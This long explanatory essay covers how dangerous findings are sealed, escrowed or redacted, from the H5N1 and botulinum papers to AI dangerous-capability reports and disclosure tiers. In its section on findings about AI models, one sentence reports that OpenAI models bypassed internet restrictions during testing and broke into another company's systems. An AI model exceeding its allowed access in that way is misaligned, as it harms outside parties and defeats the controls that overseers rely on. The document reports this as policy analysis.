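# Escrowed, sealed and restricted-circulation findings about hazardous capabilities

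## What it means to seal a dangerous finding

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. The antitoxin they tried did not neutralise it. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, the researchers published the discovery but withheld the toxin's gene sequence because someone could have used it to make the poison before an effective antitoxin existed.

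A hazardous finding is a result showing that something dangerous can be done, or how to do it. Such findings turn up in virology and software security, and more recently in tests of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do for an attacker. A laboratory, company or government that suspects a danger can decline to investigate, which keeps everyone ignorant and does not always free it of legal responsibility. It can investigate and publish, which informs both defenders and attackers. Or it can investigate and seal the finding, which means letting only a trusted holder know the dangerous part. The public may get the rest immediately, later or never.

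Some fields are more used to withholding dangerous findings than others. Software researchers routinely keep a vulnerability quiet until the vendor has had time to fix it, and governments have long used secrecy orders to stop inventors from disclosing the contents of patent applications. The practice is newer in biology. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, an editorial prompted by the botulinum papers, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier life-science publication redacted for security reasons, although two papers on H5N1 bird flu had come close in 2011–2012.

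### How true information does harm

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm that false information does.

He sorted the hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from the general idea alone, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible leads someone to repeat it. An attention hazard can exist even when the ideas and data are already published, because an attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and publicity about an especially potent one shortens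 the search.

By these definitions, the California team dealt with the data hazard and accepted the other two. Anyone who read the announcement learned that a botulinum toxin might resist the available antitoxins. Bostrom also warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

Bostrom catalogued types of information hazard but did not try to estimate how common or severe the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling a finding an information hazard does not by itself justify withholding it. Researchers can also be wrong about how dangerous their finding is. In 2015 a team from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin found that existing antitoxins completely blocked the California toxin in mice and in cell cultures. Susan Maslanka, the study's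 first author, told CIDRAP that the California researchers had used an older military antitoxin, which she guessed was less potent.

### Information escrow

In finance, an escrow agent holds money until the buyer and seller have met agreed terms. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes the same arrangement for sensitive information. A depositor gives the information to an intermediary, who passes it on only to the recipients and under the conditions that the depositor specified beforehand.

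Ayres and Unkovic applied escrow mainly to sexual harassment. The first person to accuse a harasser has only their own word against the harasser's, so many victims wait for someone else to go first, and a repeat offender may never face a complaint. In the proposed escrow, a victim lodges the complaint with an agent, who keeps it confidential until an agreed number of further complaints about the same person have arrived. If the agreement calls for two more, the agent waits until there are three and then sends them all to the authorities. The secrecy also makes the complaints better evidence. No victim knows whether anyone has complained before, so unless the victims colluded, copying cannot explain why their accounts match.

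Ayres and Unkovic noted that agents in existing escrows have very little discretion and that their job is "largely ministerial". They also warned of orphaned deposits, which stay locked up forever because the condition for release is never met. Partly for that reason, they would let a victim bypass the escrow and complain directly at any time.

Both matters are harder with a hazardous finding. A clerk can tell whether a second complaint names the same person, but the condition for releasing the botulinum sequence required more judgment. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* quoted a journal editorial saying that the researchers had approval to publish while withholding the sequence "until appropriate countermeasures were developed". (*Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, a letter to the journal by Korch (2014), contested the suggestion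 that officials had asked for this.) Somebody has to judge when a countermeasure is appropriate. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, before anyone had published evidence that the available antitoxins worked. They had consulted the CDC, whose preliminary results were reassuring. Their decision was probably sensible, but it relied on exactly the kind of discretion that escrow normally tries to take away from the agent.

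A finder who keeps data private, with no condition for releasing it, has not put it in escrow. Much of what people loosely call escrow for dangerous research is this kind of withholding.

### The parts of an arrangement

The same six questions are useful for any arrangement: who made the finding, who holds it, who may read the withheld part, what the public is told, what condition allows release, and who checks the holder.

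Microsoft's researchers settled most of the terms in advance when they sealed a finding of their own. In computer studies that began in late 2023, they found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that slipped past the screening software DNA-synthesis companies use. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they worked in confidence with outside partners for ten months on fixes, then published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that Microsoft endowed for the purpose, holds the sensitive data and code. Anyone who wants access must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, satisfy an expert committee, and sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms. Access is tiered by how hazardous the material is. IBBIS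 can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS cannot carry on. The arrangement's weak spot is that Microsoft's account mentions nobody who vets IBBIS itself.

The California arrangement seems limited by comparison. The researchers consulted several US government agencies, including the CDC, before deciding to withhold the sequence, but they shared it with almost no one. Vetted laboratories could obtain the bacterium under federal rules, so other scientists later worked out the sequence again. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, approved of keeping the sequence from the public but objected to keeping it from fellow researchers. CIDRAP reported that he wanted "a non-conflicted third party" to handle such data, or a sunset clause that would force its release. He was concerned about academic and commercial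 conflicts of interest, because a finder who controls the data can slow down competitors.

In December 2026, a House of Commons committee and Anthropic, a leading AI developer, disagreed over whether the committee could read a redacted report in full. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The committee asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writing that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that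 withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter under the same title. Byrne accepted the case against publication but said that this did not rule out showing the report to a committee in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December.

Byrne is right that whether to publish and whom to tell are separate decisions. An argument about what rivals would learn from publication does not settle whom to tell. The exchange also shows that motives for withholding can be mixed. Bostrom's typology counts a firm's loss of trade secrets as an information hazard, but protecting trade secrets and protecting the public are very different reasons for secrecy, and a reader cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph which one applies.

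It is difficult to check the holder of a finding when the holder sets the terms. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of another Anthropic document for METR, or to redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrowing that power. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

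### Four layers

A finding has four layers: its existence, its conclusion, the method behind it, and the data. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps people plan an attack. It can keep the existence of any finding secret. It can announce that it has a result without saying what the result is. It can report that the model helps novices a good deal but withhold how it tested this. Or it can describe the test in full and withhold only the transcripts.

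Proposals for AI reporting usually arrange such options by how much they disclose. Charnock and colleagues list four levels of public disclosure for an outside review of a developer: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a similar scale for what developers share about their own tests. It runs from bare assertions about results, through methods and sample sizes, to complete reports and transcripts, with a warning that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information.

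The layers need not be removed in that order. With an attention hazard, the data may already be in the open literature, and the part worth withholding is the conclusion that they add up to something dangerous. The layers are also hard to separate cleanly. A competent reader can learn from a published conclusion that the attempt can succeed, which is Bostrom's idea hazard. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

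When researchers publish a conclusion without its data, the public also has to take it on trust, and AI safety research already gets little checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This is only a rough indication, because the study covered ten papers and had a single coder.

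The table below shows the typical form of five common arrangements. The least familiar is the sealed deposit, which lets an author prove later what a text contained on a certain date. The author can leave the text in an envelope with an academy or a notary, or publish a hash commitment, a short code that identifies the text without revealing it.

| | Redacted paper | Embargo | Secrecy order | Sealed deposit | Confidential AI report |
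|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finder** | Research team | Security researcher | Inventor | Any author | AI developer |
| **Holder** | The team, or a body such as IBBIS | Researcher and software vendor | Government | Academy, notary or the author | The developer |
| **Readers** | Vetted scientists, sometimes nobody | Those who can repair the flaw | Officials with a need to see it | Nobody before opening | Chosen outside reviewers |
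| **What the public is told** | Existence and conclusion | Little or nothing, then most of it | Usually nothing | At most, that a deposit exists | Conclusions and part of the evidence |
| **Release condition** | A countermeasure, or a lower risk | A date or a repair | The government lifts the order | A date, or the author's request | Often none |
| **Who checks the holder** | Journal editors, before publication | The researcher, who can publish if the vendor stalls | Mainly the government itself | Anyone, once the text is open | The reviewers, within agreed terms |

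### Findings about AI models

The newest hazardous findings come largely from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so a high score on a hard task is not enough. The evaluator therefore has to specify the harmful outcome, who is attempting it, what that person could already do, and what obstacles remain. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant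 effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself, so either result would be misleading if reported alone.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts, sets out what a report on such a test should contain. The report should explain which threat the test bears on and what score would rule the capability in or out. It should give the number and type of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards in force during the test, and the techniques used to draw out the model's best performance. Scores should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance, and the developer should state what it concludes about the risk. The standard also calls for a sample question with the model's response, which in chemistry or biology can itself be hazardous. In that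 case, McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave the sensitive details out of the published report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

Withholding a finding about a model is different from withholding the model. In November 2026 a British MP, David Reed, asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), covered British AI safety work in general but did not discuss the pause. Such a pause keeps the capability away from outside users, whatever the developer publishes about its tests. If the developer instead releases the model and seals the finding, every user has the means to rediscover it.

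An unreleased model can still do harm because its developer keeps running it. Charnock and colleagues cite an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

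## Deciding which findings to withhold

In late 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether two journals should publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. The board advised redaction but reversed itself four months later, with a 12 to 6 vote on one of the papers. Later in 2012 it set out criteria for such cases. AI developers and AI safety researchers have since drawn up their own. NSABB judged whole studies, while AI developers decide which parts of a report to withhold. A 2026 proposal would require anyone who wants to withhold something to justify it in writing.

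### Four attributes of a dangerous study

NSABB was concerned with dual-use research of concern, meaning research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. In NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the board held that most such research should go ahead and that scientists can publish it responsibly. Only a small part calls for changes to the content, timing or distribution of a paper. The board identified that part by four attributes:

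- The research produces virus strains that spread more easily, cause worse disease or have some comparable change, and that could do substantial harm to populations of mammals or other animals.
- The harm could come soon, not in the distant future.
- Countermeasures do not exist, work poorly, are scarce or are otherwise vulnerable.
- Misuse would take little or no further information, and only expertise, technology or materials that are easy to get.

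Each of the four attributes needs interpretation. Results in laboratory animals may not carry over to people, and experts can disagree about how easily a reader could misuse a paper. The board also left open whether a study must have all four. It thought one could be decisive, for example if the possible harm were so great that its timing hardly mattered. It conceded that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", and cited its own split vote as evidence.

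The answers can also change over time. NSABB suggested that it may be right to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures are tested and widely available. The California botulinum toxin would have met the countermeasures attribute in 2013 but not in 2015, because existing antitoxins had by then proved effective.

All four attributes are reasons to withhold. A separate procedure, which the board printed as an appendix, also considers the benefits of publishing. Reviewers first list the risks and ask whether this is one of the very rare cases in which no benefit could justify publication. The conditions for such a case are roughly that all four attributes are present and the threat reaches large populations. Otherwise, reviewers list the benefits, weigh them against the risks, and choose whether to publish, publish with conditions, or not publish.

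### The AI companies' three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2025 it published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a guide to reporting tests of what AI models can do in biology. Tier 1 information is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for the few who have to deal with the risk, usually the developer and sometimes the evaluator or a national security agency. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

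To illustrate the sorting, suppose sourdough bread is a dangerous weapon and a company writes a report on testing whether its model, Larch, helps beginners revive a failing starter.

| Item | In the sourdough report | Usual tier | Can the result change the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Does Larch help a beginner revive a starter? | 1 | No |
| Scientific domain | Microbiology, specifically fermentation | 1 | Only for the sub-domain |
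| High-level methods | A trial of Larch against web search, plus a private 60-question quiz | 1 | No |
| Public benchmark | Full methods and score for a published baking quiz | 1 | No |
| Participants | 40 adults who had never baked bread | 1 | Only for the finer detail |
| Model tested | Larch, version 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Example task | One quiz question, with the flour blacked out | 1 | Yes |
| Analysis method | How the company scored the starters and compared the groups | 1 | Yes |
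| Main findings | 11 of 20 succeeded with Larch and 9 of 20 with web search; low risk | 1 | Yes |
| Limitations | Few participants, one kitchen | 1 | No |
| Full threat model | Who would bake, with what equipment, and where they would get stuck | 2 | Yes |
| In-depth methods | The marking scheme and trial instructions | 2 | No |
| Detailed analysis | Which steps Larch helped with most | 2 | Yes |
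| Model enhancements | Extra training on baking, and a recipe-search tool | 2 | Yes |
| Specific vulnerability | A way round Larch's refusal to discuss bread | 3 | Yes |
| Training data | The texts behind the extra training | 3 | No |
| Private dataset | The other 59 quiz questions | 3 | No |

Now suppose that 19 of the 20 beginners with Larch had succeeded. The company could publish little more than an overall risk level. If the test also exposed a way round Larch's safeguards, the company should delay the public findings until it had fixed the problem. Whether it should still name Larch is unclear, because the Forum favours naming a model that is already on the market, so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere advises against publishing that a particular model has a seriously exploitable weakness.

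The method for bypassing the safeguards is the only item with a suggested time for release. The company could share it more widely after a patch or after a preset period; the Forum gives 12 months as an example. With a fixed period, nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed, but the period could end before the company has a fix.

In the table's version, Larch made almost no difference, and the company wants to announce that the model cannot help beginners. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness about every item when a developer makes such a claim. They reason that there is less to hide if the capability is absent, and that outsiders need to check a claim that a safety argument depends on. This seems right for the methods, because a weak model and a weak test produce the same low score, and a trial with 20 people per group could easily miss a real effect. It is less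 convincing for the threat model, since a detailed plan for causing harm is just as useful to an attacker even if the AI model failed to carry it out.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how much the test format can affect a score. In that report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's creators later ran their harder, recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Outsiders could explain the difference because OpenAI had stated which format it used.

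Reed and colleagues compared that report and two others, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the STREAM reporting standard. None of the three included an example question or full details of elicitation, the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Shortly before the reports came out, the Forum, to which all three companies belong, had recommended publishing a redacted example question. It had put elicitation details in Tier 2, but noted that many experts wanted them public.

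*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would put developers at a disadvantage if they keep evidence secret. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would let authors show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel. Authors who cannot show the panel their evidence could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

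### A written case for each restriction

The Forum puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to share. Navaie puts it on whoever wants to withhold, in a proposed code for AI safety research. A committee would fill in and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk;
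4. the level of disclosure chosen, from fully public to delayed release;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. If the knowledge is proprietary, an AI company could use its own safety team in place of the external expert, but it would still need a named outside reviewer for any serious safety claim. For claims that justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on people.

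A public log would then record that a restriction exists, along with the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of those who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the committee's membership or a failure to reconsider on time. At least half of the members hearing a challenge would have to be new to the case.

The form would help to separate public safety from commercial secrecy, because a company that wanted only to protect a trade secret would struggle to say who could misuse the material and how. But the form has no section on what the world loses if the finding stays sealed, which NSABB's procedure requires reviewers to consider. It also doesn't set how much harm would justify a restriction, so two careful committees could complete it and reach opposite decisions. Navaie presents the code as a proposal that still needs trials.

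### Who should decide

Suppose that five laboratories independently make the same hazardous finding. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The finding stays sealed only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 41%.

If each of N finders has an independent probability p of mistakenly publishing a hazardous finding, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). It arises even though nobody in their model is selfish and the finders' estimates are correct on average, because whoever is most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone.

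The curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose a finding ought to be published, any one of five reviewers can veto it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that the finding stays sealed is again 41%. If the five decide by majority vote instead, at least three have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%, whether the mistake is to publish or to withhold. These figures assume that the reviewers err independently. Experts with similar training may share a blind spot, and a vote gives less protection against that.

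Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious way to do this is to talk to the others, but discussing a hazardous finding may itself spread it. A finder can instead imagine being the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether publishing would still seem wise. Another option is to publish only if a majority of those able to publish would probably vote for it. Both methods are hard to apply when a finder does not know who else has the result.

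The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes that the curse affects every kind of agent. The original paper partly supports this, showing that sufficiently rational agents can allow for the curse even without communicating.

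Navaie's committee would restrain a single overconfident researcher, but not five laboratories that each have their own committee. NSABB's advice has the same weakness, because the board wanted institutions to make most of these decisions, guided by internationally agreed principles. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that if every country defers to its own laws, the most permissive country decides.

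### The case for sharing by default

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argued for publishing what language models could do, although some AI safety researchers worried that this would speed up the development of more dangerous ones. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond to capabilities they know about. The people advancing AI fastest already understood the models well, so publication would mainly inform everyone else. Faster progress now would also use up easy improvements and slow progress later, when extra time would be more valuable. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

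He accepted that small groups should not act against a consensus about risk, but believed that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing. He also denied that secrecy was the safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could itself be catastrophic. His argument was mostly about the risk of AI escaping human control, and the downside he weighed was faster AI progress. It applies much less to a finding that would help someone make a weapon.

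Christiano wrote the essay at the request of ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR. The team was more cautious in practice. *Potential risks of publication and our response* (ARC Evals, 2023) explains why the team removed full transcripts and detailed accounts of strengths and weaknesses from a report on AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves. The team's best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk and that most of the relevant people would approve, but it erred on the side of caution because some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns. This comes close to the veto version of the curse, since a minority's doubts outweighed the approval expected from the majority. The worry had some basis, as the creator of Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, said that a published description of the team's tests had inspired it. ARC Evals let safety researchers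 ask for the withheld material but set no date for reconsidering its release.

Leading developers now routinely publish their main conclusions about dangerous capabilities, as Christiano wanted, and withhold much of the detail, as ARC Evals did. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic promises public risk reports with as few redactions as possible, and private versions for outside reviewers. But it redacted key sections of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released that month.

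The idea of tiers has spread too. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing broad insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. According to the Forum's May 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, its six member companies have a working channel for such material, covering capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Publications* page still labelled its reporting tiers preliminary in September 2026.

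Developers still have a good deal of discretion over what to redact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's promise to publish its evaluations while limiting information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. The reviewers scored the company's commitments on sharing results at 75% and asked it to state its redaction criteria in advance.

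## Publishing a redacted paper and giving vetted readers the rest

In 2011 NSABB proposed that two journals print the conclusions of the H5N1 papers while approved scientists and health officials received the methods and data privately. The journals were willing to print redacted papers on certain conditions. Nobody managed to set up the private distribution, and four months later the board advised publication. California's health department published its botulinum papers in 2013 with no system for sharing what it had withheld. Microsoft had a system for this in place when its paper came out in 2025.

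### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 59% of those known to have caught it. It did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists were unsure whether it could ever spread among mammals. In 2011 two teams with US government funding showed that it could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

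The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had wanted this kind of work since 2006, when it convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly discussed the danger of misuse, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* feature reprinted in *Scientific American*. So the security review began only after both teams had written up their results.

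On 12 October 2011, eight members of NSABB began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review. After five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended a restriction before, and in 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus. The US health department accepted the advice in December and passed it to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it.

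They agreed reluctantly and, CTV News reported, on condition that someone set up a system to give the missing details to health authorities and other flu researchers who needed them. US officials said they would try to build one. On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, to give governments time to find a solution. They later extended the pause.

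The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, according to the meeting's report, which is reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They preferred full publication, once WHO and others had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. Most of the participants were academic flu researchers, so their preference for openness is not surprising.

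NIH then asked NSABB to review the papers again. On 29 and 30 March the board read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. Some members understood for the first time that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications.

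NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that they could help health officials track dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term and that the benefits would take longer.

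Even then, the board advised Fouchier not to add any information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote in a leaked letter that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further unpublished result. He thought the board had only "kicked the can down the road" to the next manuscript.

The health department accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

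### Why nobody built the access system

The WHO meeting had listed what an access system would need. Someone had to decide who qualified, run the system, send the details securely to laboratories around the world, and keep readers from passing them on. Governments would also have to agree on who was liable if something went wrong. The participants thought nobody could settle all this quickly. In *One Study, Two Paths*, NSABB member Ken Berns said that "no agency was willing to take it on".

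Export-control law made the problem much worse. The United States and the Netherlands restrict the export of goods and information that could be used for weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share their results openly, as Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). Once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit who could read the details, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss those details freely with colleagues abroad.

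Perversely, US law would let the authors publish the details to everyone, but sharing them with only a few trusted people might require a licence for each foreigner in the group. Many of those who could best use the details worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people.

Both governments granted special licences that let the foreign experts at the March meeting read the revised papers, on paper copies that they had to hand back. That worked for a few advisers in one room, but it would have been much harder for public health laboratories on several continents, which would need to keep and use the information.

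A different difficulty was that freedom-of-information laws might force a public laboratory or health ministry that received the details to release them to anyone who asked. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that such laws in other countries, together with export controls, made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly.

Redaction also faced a political obstacle. Flu researchers depend on countries sending them samples of local viruses, and in 2011, after years of dispute, WHO's members had agreed a framework under which countries that share viruses also share in the benefits. The board worried that a redacted paper would undermine this agreement, because officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, were likely to see it as the United States keeping the results for itself.

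US policy had no middle category either. A 1985 directive from the Reagan administration left the results of government-funded basic research either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classifying the flu papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified."

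By the March meeting the board's choice had narrowed to publishing everything or nothing. Michael Imperiale, a member who voted to publish both papers, told NPR that this was a big reason for the reversal. In its written findings, the board called for an access system but did not cite the lack of one as a reason for changing course. The 12 to 6 vote is therefore weak evidence that the members had come to think the details harmless. Some of the majority might have voted for redaction again if it had been available, and CTV News quoted one member saying the board would have preferred it.

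NSABB urged the US government to promptly develop a system for the next such case, but said in its November 2012 report that designing one was beyond the report's scope. Arturo Casadevall, another board member, told NPR in April 2014 that there was still no agreed way to get sensitive findings to the scientists who needed them.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's home government, in the Netherlands, also intervened after learning of the dispute from the debate in the United States. The US government's funding gave it some influence over publication, but the Dutch government saw an export licence as its only instrument, according to slides on the episode hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*. Fouchier told NPR that once the paper reached an American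 journal, the journal would have a constitutional right to print it.

Fouchier argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt from Dutch export licensing. In April 2012 he said he would submit the paper without a licence (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, 2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence the same month. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court.

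In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence, which meant similar Dutch studies would need one too. Erasmus appealed, and the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the appeal court saw no case to decide and the lower court should never have heard the dispute.

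After three years of litigation, it was still unclear whether Dutch researchers needed permission to submit such papers to a journal. The annulment removed a precedent for treating a submission as an export, but the appeal court did not rule that permission was unnecessary. A scientist with a similar finding could be sure of getting a ruling only by defying the government and risking prosecution.

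### Arguments over redaction

Osterholm argued for redaction because a journal can print withheld details later but cannot take back what it has published. "You can't unring a bell," he told colleagues more than once. Casadevall at first feared that redaction would be a slippery slope, but he came to support it because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several other members still believed in May 2012 that publishing with controlled access would have been the best course.

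Critics doubted that the details would have stayed secret. The WHO participants noted that both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Ebright, who thought the research should never have received funding, said that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak.

These are good reasons to doubt that redaction would have stopped an expert, but it might have stopped others. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) distinguish between a few highly capable adversaries, who can probably find a result themselves, and a larger number of less skilled ones, for whom finding even an easy result may be a real obstacle. Publication may therefore help the less skilled group much more. How much redaction would have achieved depends on which group could realistically have made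 and used such a virus, and the board's members disagreed about how directly the paper would help anyone do so.

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publication. Supporters said that people monitoring wild viruses needed to know which changes to look for. The dissenters replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, that focusing on the laboratory results could distract from more important changes, and that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. Osterholm complained that the board had heard a great deal about the value of monitoring but received no briefing on how well it worked. He called the meeting one-sided, but the NIH official who ran the board disagreed.

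The WHO participants rejected redaction partly because they believed health authorities needed the data urgently. That argument is much weaker if the dissenters were right about monitoring, because the authorities could not have made much use of the data for some time, and a year's delay to build an access system would have done little harm.

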